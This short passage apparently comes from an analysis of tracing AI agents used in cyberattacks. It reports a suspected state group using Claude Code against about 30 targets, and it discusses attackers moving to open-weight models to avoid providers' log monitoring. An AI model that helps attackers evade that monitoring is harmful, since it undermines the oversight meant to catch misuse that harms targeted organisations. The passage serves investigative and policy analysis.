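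Some serious attackers use hosted models too. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state group that used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 targets. Hosted models are convenient and usually more capable, but attackers who expect providers to search their logs have a reason to switch to open-weight models. The loss of capability may not stop them, since in late 2025 Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

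Permanent identifiers could cover a privately run agent if its operator cooperated. The retailer might well cooperate in return for better access to websites, but a criminal would not.

Investigators would then have to rely on the internet address. Many operators will rent the expensive hardware that large models need, so a hosting company may still have a customer account and payment records.
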